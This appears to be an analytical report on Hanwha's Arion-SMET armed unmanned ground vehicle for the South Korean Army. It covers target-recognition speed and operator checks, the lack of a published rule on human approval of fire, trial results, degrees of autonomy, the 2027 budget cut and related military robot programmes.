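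If the operator needs ten seconds for these checks, they took up a quarter of the 40-second process with the old software and take up two thirds of the 15-second process with the new software. The operator would now be the slowest part of the process, and would feel pressure to hurry in a firefight. If operators used to watch the target during the 30 seconds the old software took, the faster software also gives them less time to notice a mistake. The Army could avoid this by training operators to spend some of the 25 seconds they gain on a closer look.

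The problem gets worse if one operator runs several vehicles, as the Army wants. Two vehicles could recommend targets at the same time, and the operator would have to examine one target before looking at the other.

Hanwha's claim also covers only speed. The press accounts give no rate of false identifications or missed targets, and they do not describe the distance, light or number of people in the scene when Hanwha measured the five seconds. Smoke and camouflage would presumably make recognition harder, and the Army's exercises send these vehicles forward under smoke. Without error rates, it is impossible to tell how often the operator would have to overrule the software.

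### Is there a rule?

Park Mae-hun described how Hanwha thinks people should use the weapon, but the statement does not bind the Army. No published Army requirement or Ministry of National Defense rule appears to specify who must approve fire from an armed UGV. The contract or the classified part of the requirement may do so, or the Army may intend to apply its ordinary rules for opening fire.

MLex's *South Korea working on standards for AI-applied weapons development* reports that DAPA's technology and quality-management arm has set up a working group on weapons that use AI. The group has around 30 experts and is drafting standards for safety and reliability, according to Digital Watch's *Defence AI Centre at heart of Korean strategy*. Such standards could be very useful here, for instance if they required companies to measure false identifications. But a weapon that is reliable could still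 fire without a person's approval.

MLex's *South Korea to move decisively in adopting AI in defense operations* reports that the defence ministry also planned a comprehensive policy paper on AI for early 2026, which would be a natural place for a rule on human control. South Korea's submission to the United Nations on military AI is less helpful because it responds to a resolution that focused specifically on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons.

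Japan and the United States have published more. Japan's defence ministry announced in 2025 that it would not permit research or development of weapons in which AI selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'... Restrictions on Development of Uncontrollable Weapons*. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons and explicitly includes remotely operated armed vehicles. A vehicle like the Arion-SMET would therefore come under the directive even if a person always fired the gun.

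Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, says the South Korean military is moving rapidly from discussing AI policy to using AI, partly because it has too few people to serve as sentries. A public rule would be easier to write before the first vehicles reach units in 2027 than after soldiers have developed their own habits.

### What soldiers have tried and what Hanwha has shown

Soldiers have tried most of the driving functions, but the detailed accounts cover earlier vehicles. Yang's report on the 2021 prototype, based on a Hanwha announcement, lists what the original four-wheeled vehicle did in the Army's 2019 trials. European Security & Defence describes the American test in Hawaii in December 2023, also based on a company announcement. In the table, a dash means these accounts do not report the ability.

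| Ability | Earlier vehicles in military trials | 2026 model at Changwon |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | South Korean Army, 2019 and 2021; US forces, 2023 | Shown |
| Following a soldier | South Korean Army, 2019; US forces, 2023 | Shown |
| Waypoint or GPS-guided driving | South Korean Army, 2021; US forces, 2023 | – |
| Driving to a preset destination | – | Shown |
| Avoiding obstacles | South Korean Army, 2019 | – |
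| Returning by itself | South Korean Army, 2019 | – |
| EasyGO handover | – | – |
| Weapon | Remote firing after detecting gunshots, South Korean Army, 2019 | Tracked a target while moving |

The publicly known measures from the Army's competition tests show little about how well the vehicle drives itself, though the tests may well have covered all these functions. The vehicle's reported run without a breakdown is better evidence about its motors and wheels than about its software.

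The best information on rough terrain comes from a test in Hawaii. Marines first trained for three days on packed and soft sand, sandy clay and rutted roads. The test then lasted a week and covered most of the driving modes, but the published account gives no results, such as how often a person had to take over. Beaches are also a poor substitute for steep, wooded Korean hills, though they are relevant to South Korea's Marine Corps, which will receive some of the vehicles.

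### How far this is from full autonomy

The Arion-SMET's functions fall at different points on a scale from remote control to full autonomy.

| Degree of autonomy | What the person does | Functions of the Arion-SMET |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Drives or aims throughout | Remote driving |
| Assistance | Leads or decides while software does part of the task | Following; finding and tracking targets |
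| Autonomy on a prepared route | Sets the route or destination and can intervene | Waypoints; driving to a chosen destination |
| Full autonomy | Sets the mission and leaves the rest to software | None shown |

The Arion-SMET's return after a lost link is hard to classify because the task is fairly easy, since the vehicle follows an existing route, but nobody can intervene if something goes wrong. The vehicle is therefore most independent after losing its link, without anyone having decided that it should be.

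The largest gap is between following a prepared route and finding a new one. The Hawaii test included "exploratory manoeuvring", which seems to mean driving without a prepared route, but the report does not describe how the vehicle performed. Hanwha has paid for research on this problem. KAIST SGVR Lab's *Our Lab Successfully Completes A Project with Hanwha Aerospace* describes software that plans a path according to the terrain and avoids moving obstacles. The university team demonstrated it at Hanwha's Boeun plant, but the laboratory does not say whether the Arion-SMET uses any of this software.

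최 reported on 1 September 2026 that Hanwha aims to have vehicles capable of fully autonomous missions by 2035, but did not define such a mission or say whether it would include firing. If Park Mae-hun's principle still holds then, a vehicle could scout or deliver supplies by itself but would need a person's permission before shooting at anything it had identified on video.

The Army could need fewer soldiers well before its supply vehicles can complete every mission alone, because one operator could look after several vehicles if each needed help only occasionally. Calibre Defence's *Hanwha’s plan for MUM-T with heavy autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues that the company's planned heavier vehicles also depend on solving this "one to many" problem. No published demonstration of the Arion-SMET shows one person controlling several vehicles. Park Mae-hun said at Changwon that there would be little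 reason to use unmanned systems if the military operated as before, and urged it to test new ways of using them in combat experiments.

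## Budget, delivery and the other ground robots

DAPA has signed a contract for the Arion-SMET, but the government's draft budget for 2027, when deliveries are due to begin, includes almost no money for it. The same draft increases total spending on unmanned systems by half. Most of the other ground robots that a mixed brigade would use are still in trials or development, though bomb-disposal robots have far more funding than the Arion-SMET.

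### The contract

DAPA and Hanwha signed the production contract on 4 September 2026. Asia Economy had reported that Hanwha was aiming for August. The total budget is 49.63 billion won, roughly $37 million. Army and Marine Corps infantry units will receive the vehicles in stages from 2027, according to *한화, K9·천무 무인화 추진…2030년 UGV 풀라인업 구축* (최, 2026). Army Technology expects fielding to continue into 2028.

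In an article published on 1 September, before the contract, 최 gave 2028 as the starting date. The Korean term in that article refers to entry into service, which can come some time after the factory delivers the first vehicle, so the dates may not conflict.

The number of vehicles is not public. DAPA left it out of the 2024 tender, and press accounts of the contract give neither a quantity nor a unit price. Without these figures, outsiders cannot work out how many battalions will get the vehicle or whether South Korea is paying a good price.

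Hanwha will build the Arion-SMET in Changwon, at the site where it makes the Chunmoo rocket launcher and the launchers for two air-defence missiles. The company says more than 98 per cent of the vehicle is domestically made, which should help with repairs and spare parts.

A later purchase of about 500 billion won, ten times the present budget, is under consideration, according to *K방산 키운다더니… 한화에어로 무인차량 예산 97% 칼질* (김, 2026).

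### The gap in the 2027 budget

The cabinet approved the draft budget on 1 September, three days before DAPA signed the contract. The draft would raise investment in manned-unmanned systems from 800 billion won to 1.2 trillion, according to *국방비, 73조⋯KF-21 예산 두배·핵잠 예산 첫 반영* (최, 2026). On 7 September, 김 published project figures that Yu Yong-weon, an opposition member of the National Assembly's defence committee, had obtained from DAPA. DAPA had asked for 8.8 billion won for the multipurpose unmanned vehicle in 2027, but the draft included 350 million.

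That is a cut of 96 per cent, and the remaining sum is less than 1 per cent of the programme's total budget. Even the full request would have covered only 18 per cent, so either earlier budgets already provided much of the money or most of the payments were always due after 2027. If earlier budgets provided much of it, the cut matters less, because DAPA might be able to pay for the first vehicles with money it already has. 김 does not report how much earlier budgets provided.

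The explanation given is that South Korean unmanned technology is not yet good enough. 김's companion article, *“수출 정조준”… K방산, 홀대에도 국내 무인전력 수주경쟁* (2026), cites several failures as evidence, but all of them involve drones. The table lists the test results alongside the amounts of money involved.

| Project | DAPA's request for 2027 | Government draft | Share granted | Test record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
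| Multipurpose unmanned vehicle | 8.8bn won | 0.35bn won | 4% | Judged fit for combat use |
| Coastal reconnaissance drone | 43.4bn won | 0.24bn won | 0.6% | Fell short of the standard in 2026; testing stopped |
| Rifle-carrying drone | 10.3bn won | 4.3bn won | 42% | Both models offered in 2026 failed the requirements |
| Medium-range attack drone, to be bought abroad | 40.3bn won | 38.4bn won | 95% | – |

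Poor test results could explain what happened to the coastal drone, but not why a vehicle that passed its tests received 4 per cent of the amount requested while a drone for which no model had passed received 42 per cent. 김 also mentions a South Korean attack drone that crashed four seconds after take-off in August, but this is no more relevant to the Arion-SMET than the other failures are.

Timing seems a more likely reason. The vehicle competition was running more than a year late, and there was still no contract when the cabinet approved the draft. Budget officials may have doubted that DAPA could spend 8.8 billion won on the vehicle in 2027. The rifle-carrying drone doesn't fit this explanation well either, since it also had no winner. 김 quotes no official explaining why the vehicle's budget was cut.

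김 cites critics who see a preference for foreign equipment. The attack drone in the table fits that complaint, and the military had already bought 180 Polish Warmate attack drones. But one well-funded import is weak evidence of a general policy, particularly because two of the three domestic projects in the comparison had failed their tests.

Hanwha told 김 that it would keep preparing for production as planned, whatever happened to the budget. 김 attributes this confidence to the contract, under which the project continues. But the contract does not add money to the 2027 budget, so if DAPA cannot fill the gap from another source, Hanwha may have to build vehicles before it is paid for them, or some of the 2027 deliveries may slip into 2028.

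### What the National Assembly changed

On 16 November, the Assembly's defence committee proposed adding a net 1.42 trillion won to the defence budget, including about 800 billion for the weapons spending that DAPA manages, as 박 (2026) reported in *KF-21·아파치 예산 늘었는데…GOP·자폭드론은 왜 깎였나*. The committee can only propose amendments, and most of this increase was later dropped.

On 2 December the full Assembly approved a defence budget of 72.66 trillion won, about 622 billion won less than the government had proposed. *KF-21 무장·아파치 성능개량 추가 예산 무산…72조 국방비의 명암* (박, 2026) reports that the budget did not include the additional funds sought for the KF-21 fighter's weapons and for upgrades to Apache helicopters. The Korea Herald's *2027 defense budget to rise 7.3%, surpassing 70 tr-won mark* (2026) attributes the reduction mainly to a stronger won, which made imported weapons cheaper.

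It is still unclear whether the Assembly restored the Arion-SMET's funding. *하사 1호봉 월 보수 300만원 수준으로... 내년 국방예산 사상 첫 70조원 돌파* (함, 2026) reports that the defence ministry will keep adding bomb-disposal and legged robots, but does not mention the multipurpose vehicle.

The Assembly could have restored the 8.45 billion won cut from DAPA's request for the vehicle, but so far there is no evidence that it did. It added 192.6 billion won to selected projects while cutting others. *내년 국방예산 72조6559억 확정* (이, 2026) lists 92.5 billion for moving units from Gwangju air base and 37.7 billion for people affected by military noise. 함 reports that research on drone swarms gained another 15 billion. That leaves about 47 billion won of additions not itemized in either report, more than five times the cut. A press summary could easily omit a restored sum this small.

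It also reports that spending on AI and manned-unmanned systems will rise from 496.8 billion won in 2026 to 721.3 billion in 2027. The draft compared its figure of 1.2 trillion won with 800 billion for 2026, so the two totals must cover different sets of projects, and the lower figure does not mean that the Assembly cut the draft's total to 721.3 billion.

The final budget includes 28.5 billion won for new trials of physical AI in transport, guarding bases and handling dangerous materials, jobs where the ministry expects machines to save many soldiers. The trials will receive more than three times what DAPA requested for the Arion-SMET in 2027, although carrying supplies is one of the vehicle's main jobs.

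### The other robots in a mixed brigade

The Army would use the Arion-SMET alongside several other machines. The table covers government programmes only, and a dash means no separate figure is available.

| Programme | Stage in late 2026 | Known funding |
|---|---|---|
| Arion-SMET | Production contract; deliveries from 2027 | 49.63bn won in total |
| Bomb-disposal robots | Expansion planned; used in exercises | 169.9bn won in the 2027 draft |
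| K-CEV engineering vehicle | Field pilot before a decision on production | 33.8bn won for development |
| Unmanned search vehicle | Development, scheduled to end in September 2026 | – |
| Legged robots | Army trials; expansion planned | – |
| Brigade radio network | Demonstration contract until 2027 | 15.3bn won |
| Control of several robots at once | Research | – |

Bomb-disposal robots have by far the largest budget. The government's draft gave them 19 times what DAPA had requested for the Arion-SMET. Their task is also easier to define. An operator sends the robot to a suspected bomb or mine and uses it to work on the device from a distance. Army Recognition describes one model, the BREVIS, developed by the state-run Agency for Defense Development. It uses ground-penetrating radar to search for buried mines, including those without metal parts, and carries X-ray equipment, grippers, cutters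 and a water jet for disabling what it finds.

The K-CEV carried a robot of this kind in the exercise of 26 February 2026. The exercise is the clearest published example of how the programmes could work together. Eight small drones first searched the area, and crewed fighting vehicles and mortars fired on the positions they found. The K-CEV then moved up to the obstacles without a crew. Its weapon station detected targets automatically, and remote operators directed the fire. The vehicle then released its robot to check the planned lane for mines. A K600 engineer tank, which normally has a crew, opened the lane, and a smaller unmanned vehicle scouted beyond it before the infantry followed.

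Army Recognition writes that this method should cut breaching time by more than half and reduce casualties, but the article gives no measured times. The K-CEV's remote control has a range of just over 1 km with a clear line of sight, so its operators would still have to work fairly close to the obstacle. If the pilot goes well, the K-CEV could replace old trucks and armoured carriers in engineer units.

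The article does not identify the small scouting vehicle. It could have been a prototype of the unmanned search vehicle, whose development was scheduled to end seven months later, but the exercise does not show how far that programme has progressed. It is also unclear whether development finished on time.

Legged robots can climb stairs and cross broken ground that would stop a wheeled vehicle, but they carry much less. The Vision 60, which the arms company LIG D&A (formerly LIG Nex1) showed in Seoul in August, weighs 50 kg. 최 reported on 1 September that it can carry at least 20 kg on flat ground, but that the recommended load is about 10 kg to allow for slopes and rough terrain. The published payloads for the Arion-SMET are 450 to 550 kg, or 45 to 55 times that recommended load. A squad could use a legged robot to look inside a building or carry a radio jammer, but would still need a vehicle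 for ammunition and casualties. The Vision 60 is a company product, and its appearance at a trade show does not mean the Army has chosen it.

### Connecting the machines

All these robots depend on a radio link, which hills can block. LIG Nex1 won a 15.3 billion won contract to develop a mobile ad hoc network (MANET) for brigades and smaller units, which could reduce this problem. Each radio can connect directly to others without a base station, according to BizHankook's *MANET Project*. In principle, a vehicle behind a hill could send its video to a drone overhead, which would relay it to the operator.

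LIG Nex1 is to produce versions of the network equipment for drones, soldiers and vehicles. BizHankook does not report whether the Arion-SMET will carry one. The project runs until 2027 under the rapid demonstration scheme, so the first vehicles could reach infantry units before the Army decides whether to buy the network more widely.

This competition also ended in a complaint. Huneed, a smaller firm that had already supplied the Army with radios of this type, complained to DAPA's audit office without success. An industry official told BizHankook that large companies start about six points ahead because the scoring rewards things like workforce size. The scoring may be unfair to small companies, but it probably didn't decide the result, because Huneed finished ten points behind LIG Nex1.

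The Army also wants each operator to run several machines. Hyundai Rotem, which lost the vehicle competition, is leading a research project on this for the industry ministry. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Rotem wins 2 state-backed R&D projects for AI robotics* reports that the company is to develop software that lets a few people direct several kinds of robot with spoken or written instructions.

An operator might order a vehicle to take water to a squad, and order a legged robot to check the path ahead, without steering either. The software would have to turn each order into a route and a series of actions, and the operator would need to notice if these didn't match the order. The robots would also need to move well enough on their own to carry it out.

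Hyundai Rotem plans to use the software on its own HR-Sherpa and legged robots. The Army would benefit more if the software also worked with Hanwha's vehicle, but The Korea Times mentions no such plan.

The company's second project is for the Agency for Defense Development. It combines a simulator for testing robots on virtual terrain with a modular four-legged robot that has detachable wheels and can carry a robotic arm or explosive detectors. Both projects are research, and neither includes an order for the Army.

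### Company plans and parade models

Hanwha's plans go well beyond its contract. 최 reported on 17 September that the company wants six basic UGV platforms by 2030, ranging from small vehicles like the Arion-SMET to a tracked combat robot of under 20 tonnes and a heavy combat vehicle of about 30 tonnes. By 2029 it also aims to have the technology to run the K9 howitzer, the Chunmoo and a future infantry fighting vehicle with or without a crew. 최 reports no government order for the heavier robots.

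The K9A3, a version of the K9 howitzer that Hanwha eventually wants to operate without a crew, is planned for the mid-2030s, according to Kim (2026), in *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons*. Crewless howitzers would therefore not enter service in 2029 even if the technology were ready by then. Hyundai Rotem expects to develop a tank that works with unmanned systems in the early to mid-2030s.

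Foreign sales could give Hanwha another reason to keep its production line running. Romania, Canada and Finland have reportedly requested information about the Arion-SMET, which the company demonstrated in Romania in May, but such requests do not commit a country to buy.

A public display can be a poor guide to a programme's progress. At the 2025 Armed Forces Day ceremony, the defence ministry presented seven types of drone and ground robot for the first time, but two of the aircraft were mock-ups, BizHankook reported in *Armed Forces Day Highlights ‘Unmanned Assets’*. One was of a stealth drone whose development had reportedly stopped after research cuts and restarted under the new government. The other was of an experimental aircraft that was not due to demonstrate formation flight until 2027.

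The three ground systems at the ceremony were real: a bomb-disposal robot, a robot for mapping tunnels and a set of three armed robots that work together. They are therefore further along than the two aircraft, but a working robot can still be years from reaching ordinary units. Of the three systems, only the bomb-disposal robot has its own sum in 최's account of the 2027 draft.
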